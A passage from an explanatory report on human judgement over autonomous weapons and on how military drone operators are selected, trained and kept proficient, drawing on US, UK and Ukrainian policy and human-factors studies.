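The directive's wording may also change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS reported that the bill does not specify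 what that judgment would involve.

British policy, like American policy, allows a commander to approve a mission without approving each target in it. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Britain also said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, a commitment the American directive does not contain. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a set of rules for putting its AI policy into practice.

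### Approving each target or a whole mission

The best argument for having an operator approve each target is that the operator looks at it just before the attack, with information that nobody had when planning the mission. Software is also likely to repeat its mistakes. If it misidentifies school buses as troop carriers, eight vehicles may make the same error within minutes, but an operator who spots the first bus can refuse the other seven requests to attack.

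The argument for having an operator approve each attack assumes that operators have enough time and an independent view of the target, and that they reject wrong recommendations much more often than right ones. A force can test the last assumption by planting false targets in an exercise where requests for approval arrive at a realistic rate. If operators approve attacks on nearly all the false targets, individual approval provides little protection. Such approval also requires a working link to the vehicle at the moment of attack.

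A commander who approves a mission within set limits can take an hour over the decision, with maps, analysts and a lawyer. The order might permit attacks for 30 minutes, only on air-defence radars inside a box five kilometres wide and at least a kilometre from any village. Making one careful decision in this way may well be better than making several in a hurry. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) explains that armed forces also want more autonomy because it helps vehicles survive without communications, speeds up operations and may relieve overloaded operators. It adds that AI remains brittle and open to deception, which is a reason to keep people involved.

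Approving a mission requires commanders to foresee what the weapon will encounter and to express their intentions as limits that software can follow. Anyone supervising the mission must also notice when those limits no longer fit the situation and intervene in time. The need to intervene may come after a long period with nothing to do, and people are often poor at keeping watch in those conditions.

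Just Security gives an example of how approval can go out of date. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them individually under the original approval. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may contain other vehicles and people the commander never considered.

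Limits set in advance are easiest to justify when the target is distinctive and few civilians are nearby, as with a military radar transmitting from a ship far out at sea. The lorry at the bridge is a much harder case, because it may look like any other lorry and the people around it keep moving. In that case, the operator should approve the individual target, and the force should assign each operator few enough armed vehicles to leave time to reject a target.

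## Selecting and training operators

Armed forces can draw operators from four groups: pilots of crewed aircraft, specialists trained only for uninhabited vehicles, enlisted personnel, and ordinary soldiers who fly a small drone alongside their other duties. The choice affects how long training takes and how many operators a force can have.

### Pilots, specialists and soldiers

The case for choosing pilots as operators is that steering is a small part of the job. *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) points out that Predator and Reaper pilots had to file flight plans, talk to military and civilian controllers, fly on instruments, and know their weapons and the rules of war. Pilots of crewed aircraft have already learned most of this, but they are expensive to train, and squadrons of crewed aircraft want them too.

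In September 2008 General Norton Schwartz, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warned that the service was short of pilots for uninhabited aircraft. He assigned 100 graduates of pilot training a year to fly them and ordered a trial of officers who had never trained as pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the service picked 20 captains from more than 70 volunteers. Eight of the first class passed the initial screening course in a light aeroplane, which matched the usual pass rate for pilot candidates. Passing showed that they could learn to fly a light aeroplane, but not how well they would run a Reaper mission. In 2010 the Air Force made flying uninhabited aircraft a separate career with its own training.

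The services also disagreed about rank. The US Army has long used enlisted soldiers, even for the Gray Eagle, an armed relative of the Predator. The Air Force allowed only officers to be pilots and had enlisted personnel operate the sensors. *Enlisted pilots?* (Losey, 2015) describes senior enlisted leaders disagreeing publicly about whether to change this. Matthew Caruso, of Air Force Special Operations Command, said the service had not worked out the legal implications of letting enlisted personnel release weapons. Victoria Gamble, of Air Mobility Command, replied that the Air Force had used enlisted pilots in earlier shortages and needed them again. The chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, had no doubt enlisted personnel could fly the aircraft, but wondered whether they would resent earning less than officers for the same work.

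In December 2015 the US Air Force decided to train enlisted pilots for the unarmed Global Hawk, and the first of them qualified in 2017. Officers continued to fly the armed Reaper. The debate over enlisted pilots had mostly been about authority and pay, so evidence about flying skill could not have settled it.

Small drones have changed who must be trained to fly them, because an army that wants one in every squad cannot put a career pilot in each. *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment now treats flying drones, defending against them and using uninhabited ground vehicles as basic skills. The Army is also adding expert robotics technicians, who will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems in operations, according to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*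 (Fletcher, 2026).

### Does flying experience help?

In 2002 Brian Schreiber and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested how much previous flying experience helped people learn to operate a Predator. Their groups ranged from students who had never flown to experienced Air Force pilots. In a simulator, participants learned basic manoeuvres and then landings, which Predator pilots made by hand using a camera in the nose. They finished with a reconnaissance task, in which they had to give the aircraft's camera a clear view of a target through a gap in the clouds while allowing for wind and avoiding forbidden areas.

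People with no flying experience generally took longer to learn, but extensive experience was unnecessary. Aviation Today (2005) reports, apparently from this study, that 150 to 200 flying hours were enough for most pilots to learn the steering skills for basic manoeuvres and landings. More experienced pilots did not do significantly better than less experienced ones on basic flying tasks.

Flying experience could even hinder operators. Aviation Today cites evidence that experienced pilots might have to unlearn their reliance on motion and peripheral vision, especially for landings.

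These results are now mainly of historical interest because the Reaper can land itself. The reconnaissance task tested where people put the aircraft, not how well they could recognise a disguised lorry or decide whether to attack it.

Researchers have also looked at video-game players, who are plentiful and used to controlling things on a screen. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions*, had 60 people supervise a simulated civilian cargo flight and make 21 decisions at three levels of danger. The researchers compared professional pilots, private pilots, game players and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, a fourth group with experience of neither flying nor games.

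Professional pilots and game players were the most confident. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the game players' confidence matched their accuracy about equally well at every level of danger, and that they were less overconfident overall. This is useful in a supervisor, who has to know when to ask for help. All the groups were more confident when they left a decision to the automation than when they intervened by hand.

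The study doesn't show that any keen gamer would make a good operator. The players had experience of flight simulation games, and the simulator used Microsoft's flight simulation software for its display, so it may have been familiar to them. The groups averaged 15 people, so a few unusual participants could also have shifted the results. The experiment didn't require participants to watch a screen through an uneventful night or fire a weapon.

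*Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress* describes a larger test, closer to military work, in which 101 people spent an hour supervising several simulated aircraft, analysing images and approving weapon releases. Those with more gaming experience did better on a demanding part of the surveillance work. The games may have trained their attention, or people with good visual attention may enjoy games more. The distinction matters little for selection, because the force wants people who can already do the task, but only the first explanation would justify including games in training.

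### Choosing individuals

A selection test can measure ability directly instead of relying on pilot training or gaming as a rough guide. Torrence, Nelson and colleagues (2021) reviewed 88 works on the knowledge, skills and testing of uninhabited-aircraft pilots for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They distinguish skills, such as reading a map, which people acquire through practice, from abilities, such as memory, which change little. Selection should concentrate on abilities, since a course can teach the skills.

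The review suggests that remote pilots need as much knowledge of aerodynamics and aircraft systems as onboard pilots, but may need less hand and foot coordination. It also lists dependability, adaptability and stress tolerance among the qualities researchers have identified as important.

One study in the review followed three years of performance ratings. Some abilities, including the speed at which people take in visual information, were related to ratings in the first year, but none predicted performance over the whole period. Conscientiousness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress) did predict it. One possible reason is that everyone who completes training has enough ability, so steady habits matter more. Supervisors may also be rating how easy people are to work with, not just how well they operate an aircraft.

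Torrence and colleagues found that most research identifies which qualities matter but not how much of each is enough. The US Army, however, requires its operators to reach a minimum score on an aptitude test of surveillance and communications. Nobody knows whether that minimum prevents accidents. To find out, the Army would have to admit some people who score just below it and compare their later records with those of people who score just above it.

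### Two ways to train

US Air Force officers who had never flown have typically become Reaper pilots in four stages. The lengths of the stages are approximate and have changed over the years.

1. **Flight screening.** The student flies a light aeroplane in Pueblo, Colorado, for about 40 hours, and learns how an aircraft responds and how to talk to controllers.
2. **Instrument flying.** In about ten weeks at Randolph, Texas, the student learns to fly by instruments, using simulators of a military training aircraft.
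3. **Fundamentals.** A further month introduces sensors, weapons, tactics and work with a sensor operator.
4. **The Reaper itself.** The student spends three to four months learning the aircraft and its missions, most often at Holloman in New Mexico, where pilots and sensor operators train as crews.

The new pilot then joins a squadron and learns its particular mission before flying unsupervised. In 2014 GAO put the cost of the specialist training before the Reaper course at about $65,000 a student, compared with $557,000 for conventional pilot training. This difference is a strong argument for using specialists, provided they do the job as well as conventionally trained pilots.

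The US Army's new drone specialists, known as 15X, follow a shorter path. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, describes it:

1. **Basic training.** Every recruit now gets a short introduction to drones during these ten weeks. Serving soldiers who are changing jobs skip this stage.
2. **Specialist training.** In 15 weeks at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, classes of about 30 learn to assemble, repair and fly small, medium and large drones. They fly by day and night, in woods and desert, and against soldiers playing the enemy.
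3. **The unit.** Graduates join infantry units or specialised drone teams, where they have to learn whatever equipment the unit has.

The course concentrates on large, long-range drones but also covers small attack drones flown through video goggles. Colonel Michael Gourgues, who commands the brigade responsible for the training, said his instructors had to prepare soldiers for about 30 systems. They aim for a "jack of all trades" who can learn a new drone in a few hours. Dividing the 15 weeks equally would leave half a week for each system, so the instructors have to teach what the drones have in common.

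Ukrainian training is similar in length but has a narrower purpose. Alex, the analyst from the Typhoon unit, told Gosselin-Malo that training a pilot from scratch to beginner level takes at least three months. People without a background in radios or engineering are harder to train because pilots also do repairs.

The US Army has also run a three-week course in attack drones at Fort Rucker, Alabama, since August 2025. It takes soldiers who already have another military job, so its length cannot be compared directly with the three months Alex described. Three weeks may be enough to teach a soldier to hit a target on a quiet range, but may leave little time for repairing drones and finding a way round jamming.

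### More drones than trained operators

By September 2026 the US Army had enough small attack drones to equip every squad but had not trained enough soldiers to fly them. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the Army's part of a Pentagon programme to buy such drones in large numbers, acknowledged this, according to Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. Units had accepted 12,080 drones from the first round of purchases. The programme's deadline for equipping the squads was the end of fiscal year 2026, which fell that month.

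The specialist course cannot fill this gap alone. By the end of August, when Nieberg wrote, it had produced just over 250 graduates, and Gourgues expected 770 by the end of the year. To reach that number, the course would have to train about 520 more in four months, about twice as many as it had trained until then. Even then, the Army would have about 16 of the new drones for each graduate. This ratio shows why the Army can't leave small drones to its specialists, though it doesn't measure the shortage, because the drones are expendable and ordinary soldiers will fly many of them.

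In October 2025, a leader of the Army's 25th Infantry Division argued against giving drones to squads. *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Army was finding a limit to the number of uninhabited systems a unit could handle. If a squad of nine assigns one soldier to fly a drone and another to keep watch, seven are left for other tasks.

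The Army has nevertheless chosen to spread drones widely. *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (Sampson, 2026) describes the Army's decision to close a 600-member drone battalion in Europe less than a year after forming it. Army leaders said the unit was always meant to be temporary and that drones belonged at every level, down to the squad. A single drone battalion can keep its best pilots together and pass on what they learn, but other units then have to ask for its help. Putting drones in every squad makes them available when soldiers need them, but requires continual training. If a battalion has 36 squads with two drone pilots each, and a third of the pilots leave every year, it has to train 24 new pilots a year to replace them.

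Buying the equipment has not been enough to make units good at using it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, written in September 2026 by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, cites reports that American units fared poorly against Ukrainian drone units in an exercise in Germany earlier that year. The Ukrainians had years of combat experience, so the length of American courses alone cannot explain the result.

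Ukraine is also short of pilots, and Alex said that motivated people were even harder to find. Typhoon has responded by having fewer pilots and training them better. This suits a special forces unit but would not provide enough pilots for every squad to have a drone.

### Learning to supervise several vehicles

A pilot who moves from one aircraft to four has to learn when to stop watching the most interesting one. Participants in earlier experiments became absorbed in messages or in perfecting a schedule while other vehicles needed attention, and some sent more robots into a building than they could handle. A course can have students practise checking every vehicle at set intervals, dealing with urgent problems before absorbing ones, and parking a vehicle when there are too many to watch.

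There is some evidence that people can learn to divide their attention. In 1994 Daniel Gopher, Maya Weil and Tal Bareket reported an experiment with Israeli air force cadets, some of whom spent ten hours on a computer game with several competing tasks. These cadets later did better in test flights than similar cadets who had not played. The game looked little like an aircraft, so the cadets had probably learned something about managing attention. But each cadet flew a single crewed aircraft, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether such training helps an operator control four uninhabited ones.

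Supervisors also have to learn how their automation fails. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) studied this with 12 people aged 18 to 25, most of whom had played video games for years. After 90 minutes of training, each supervised a simulated ground robot that had to shoot six enemies per mission. The robot aimed and fired by itself with high, medium or low skill, and each participant did five missions at each level. Participants could take over when they thought it would save time, for example by driving the robot closer so that it missed less often.

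Participants finished faster with practice when they used the worst robot, and their workload fell to about the same level as with the others. They hardly improved with the medium robot. Freedy and colleagues suggested that people adapt more easily to a robot with distinct faults than to one that behaves less predictably.

The order in which people used the robots also mattered. Those who began with the worst robot kept driving by hand more than the others did, even when they later had a good one. Those who began with the best robot drove little by hand with either the best or the medium one. Operators whose instructor first shows them a vehicle performing badly may therefore never let it drive itself, and those shown only perfect runs may rarely take over. With 12 participants and six possible orders, there were about two people per order, so the result needs repeating.

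Letting automation fail during training is apparently more effective than telling students that it can fail. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were given wrong diagnoses during training, and others were only told that these could occur. The first group checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

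A good exercise mixes hidden failures with correct but surprising behaviour, such as an aircraft turning away from its route to avoid a radar. If every surprise in training is a fault, students will learn to take control whenever they are surprised. The instructor should time how long students take to notice a failure, find its cause and act, because a student who is slow to notice needs different practice from one who notices and then freezes.

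Cooley and Oswalt (2024), in *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines*, propose measuring trust during such exercises through eye movements and reaction times. They treat acting on a machine's information without checking it first as a sign of greater trust. They are right that constant checking wastes the help a machine can give. But a high score could also mean overtrust, so an instructor would need to record whether the machine was right each time.

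Software updates make operators harder to select and train. *There's no "I" in HAT*, a 2021 paper by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues on teams of people and machines, points out that software can change quickly while people learn at a steadier pace. An operator may not know what an update changed, and may wrongly trust the new version because the old one was reliable. The paper recommends adaptable people who tolerate ambiguity. A force could also send out a short exercise with each update to show what the vehicle now does differently.

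### Teams that never meet

A Reaper crew may work with an image analyst in another state and a ground commander on another continent. HFM-078 concluded in 2006 that the skills people use in a team that sits together do not fully transfer to one that is spread out. Draper and colleagues listed some of the extra skills people need: handling large amounts of text, choosing between chat and voice, and settling disagreements with teammates they cannot see. They expected conflicts to escalate more easily when members came from cultures with different ways of communicating and solving problems.

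A distributed team has to agree on fixed phrases, repeat important messages back, and switch to voice when a decision is urgent. Otherwise, an analyst who has looked at a village may type "clear" to mean that the picture is sharp, and the pilot may think there are no civilians. If they were in the same room, a puzzled look might expose the mistake. Team members can practise these procedures only together, over real links or deliberately degraded ones. The same exercises can include handovers in which the outgoing operator's briefing leaves something out and the newcomer has to find it.

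Crew errors on the Predator led to training courses to reduce them. *Training Interventions to Reduce Predator Crew Errors* (Montijo, Kaiser and colleagues, 2010) describes four training measures aimed at poor coordination, misdirected attention and doing tasks in the wrong order. To show that such a course works, a force would have to compare the later errors of crews who took it with those of similar crews who did not.

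### Skills that operators stop using

HFM-078 warned that operators lose skills when automation does a task for them. Draper and colleagues thought the best remedy was probably regular, dedicated training. Alternatively, operators could sometimes do important tasks by hand instead of leaving them to the automation. Draper and colleagues also wanted operators to stay active by starting sequences and confirming the system's status, but advised against steering by hand and monitoring automation at the same time. An operator with four aircraft should therefore give three to a colleague before practising manual steering on the fourth.

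Real failures are too rare to give operators the practice they need in taking over from automation. If an automatic landing system fails once in 500 flights and an operator makes 100 landings a year, the operator will have to land by hand, without warning, about once every five years.

Operators who rely on automation may lose other skills before they lose the ability to steer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots scanned the instruments and handled the controls mostly well, if a little rustily. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. Those who said they usually followed the flight in their heads while the automation flew did better on these tasks.

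All 16 airline pilots had flown by hand for years before relying on automation. A Reaper pilot who has never landed the aircraft by hand has no manual landing skill to preserve. Refresher training for that pilot should concentrate on keeping track of several aircraft and diagnosing faults, the skills that declined most among the airline pilots.

How often operators need to practise depends on the person and the task, so a fixed annual course will be too late for some and unnecessary for others. A squadron could instead give short, unannounced tests and retrain people whose times get noticeably worse. Human error among the Army's Shadow crews rose while they were flying less, which suggests that a force that cuts flying hours should test more often.

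### What simulators teach well and badly

Researchers measure the value of a simulator by how much real practice it replaces:

Transfer effectiveness = (real hours needed without the simulator − real hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

If students need 20 hours of real flying without a simulator, but 12 after spending 16 hours in one, each simulator hour replaces (20 − 12) ÷ 16, or 0.5, hours of flying. Whether simulator training is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of hour and on how dangerous it is for a beginner to practise on the real vehicle.

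The first hours in a simulator usually help most. In a 1973 experiment by Harold Povenmire and Stanley Roscoe, student pilots who spent three hours in a simple trainer needed about five fewer hours in a light aeroplane to pass their flight test than students who did not use the trainer. Increasing the time in the trainer from seven hours to 11 saved less than one additional hour in the aeroplane. The students learned to fly from inside an aircraft, so the exact figures do not apply to uninhabited aircraft.

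A simulator for remote operators can use the same screens and controls as the real station, so crews can practise menus, checklists, radio procedure and engine failures very realistically. They can repeat an emergency ten times in an afternoon. In an attack drone simulator, beginners can crash repeatedly at no cost.

Simulators have more difficulty reproducing what happens to the vehicle itself. A student may learn in a simulator to fly through a window, but not to cope with cold batteries, a bent propeller or video that breaks up when the vehicle passes behind a hill. Simulated enemies usually behave as their programmers expected. Simulated missions also tend to be full of events, because people are reluctant to pay for uneventful hours of training, so they give students little practice in staying alert.

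A Polish project is addressing one of these weaknesses. Halldale's *Training Drone Operators to Handle the Unexpected* describes a simulator in which instructors will choose the terrain and weather, then introduce a surprise partway through the exercise. The company SIM Factor and Poland's Air Force Institute of Technology began the project in October 2026 and are due to finish in March 2029. Better decisions on real flights would be good evidence that the training works, since students who improve in the simulator may only have got used to the kinds of surprise it offers.

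Real flights can also include simulated enemies. Draper and colleagues warned that an operator might swerve to avoid an aircraft that exists only on the display and hit a real one. To prevent this, a Dutch training system for fighters marked every virtual symbol with a small "v". The mark protects the crew but also lets them see which threats are harmless, so they may not react as they would in combat.

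At the Pentagon's first "Top Drone" school, in August 2025, military and company pilots spent four days flying attack drones through a mock town in Indiana, some by radio and some through a fibre-optic cable. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon stages first ‘Top Drone’ school for operators to hone skills*, reports that the organisers planned to hold at least two schools a year and to add jamming and a wooded course. Lieutenant Colonel Matt Limeberry, who was in charge, was impressed by how well the service members found their way and identified targets. To measure the effect of practising the course in a simulator, the organisers could compare pilots who had done so with equally experienced pilots who had not.

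### Courses that go out of date

Changes in jamming can make a lesson obsolete before the student graduates. If the enemy starts blocking new frequencies every month, the safe frequencies will change three times during a 15-week course, and a graduate who relies on those memorised in the first week will lose drones. Alex said the hardest part was learning what Russian jammers were currently doing while also predicting a little of what they would do next.

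Pilots therefore need to learn to work out why they lost control, as Alex does for Typhoon. This knowledge stays useful longer than a list of frequencies, though pilots also need the current list. According to Halldale, Merkl concluded from Saber Junction, an exercise in Germany with Ukrainian and NATO troops, that soldiers should handle interference as routinely as they read a map.

Practising flying under jamming is difficult at home, because a jammer strong enough to stop a drone can also disrupt telephones and aircraft navigation nearby. The Army is working with partners that include the Federal Aviation Administration on its training. A fibre-optic drone avoids radio jamming, but its pilot has to learn not to snag the cable on trees.

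At Fort Huachuca, instructors change the material for every class. Nieberg says that a "lessons learned manager" follows public information about the war, and that the instructors argue about whether to teach more attack drones, more robotics or less airspace management. Frequent changes keep the course relevant but make it hard to evaluate, because two classes that score differently may have learned different things. The school could keep a few tests the same, such as finding the cause of a lost link, and change the rest. Earlier graduates also need the new material, so the Army has to keep teaching them.

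### Whether better automation shortens training

HFM-078 raised the possibility that highly autonomous vehicles would need operators with only general skills. Whether they would depends on which part of the job the automation takes over. The hours below are invented to illustrate how three versions of the same aircraft could affect a training course.

| Subject | Flown by hand | Automated, with the operator as backup | Automated, never flown by hand |
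|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and landing | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Airspace, radio and planning | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reading pictures and deciding what to do | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Checking automation and handling its failures | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total hours | 100 | 110 | 80 |

Automation shortens the training course only when the designer removes the operator's need to take manual control, for example by having a faulty aircraft land itself in a safe place. If the operator remains the backup, the course gets longer and the force must also pay for refresher training. Automatic landing shortens the Reaper course because the 11th Attack Squadron no longer has to teach manual landings.

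An autopilot doesn't help an operator with mission judgement, such as telling a bridging lorry from a farmer's or deciding whether a commander's order still makes sense. Flying experience may not help much either. Aviation Today reports a US Air Force finding that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement with uninhabited aircraft as enlisted operators with no previous military flight training. The comparison is rough, because the two groups may have flown different aircraft and missions. Still, the finding is some reason to teach judgement directly, with difficult cases and an instructor who asks students to explain their decisions, rather than rely on flying hours to produce it.

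Automation can increase the need for judgement. An operator who no longer has to steer one aircraft may soon be supervising four, each sending pictures and requests, and so has more decisions to make per hour. A force that wants to shorten its training course could first give the short version to a randomly chosen half of a class and the full version to the rest. It should then test both halves on missions where the automation works perfectly but the orders are ambiguous, as well as on missions where the automation fails.
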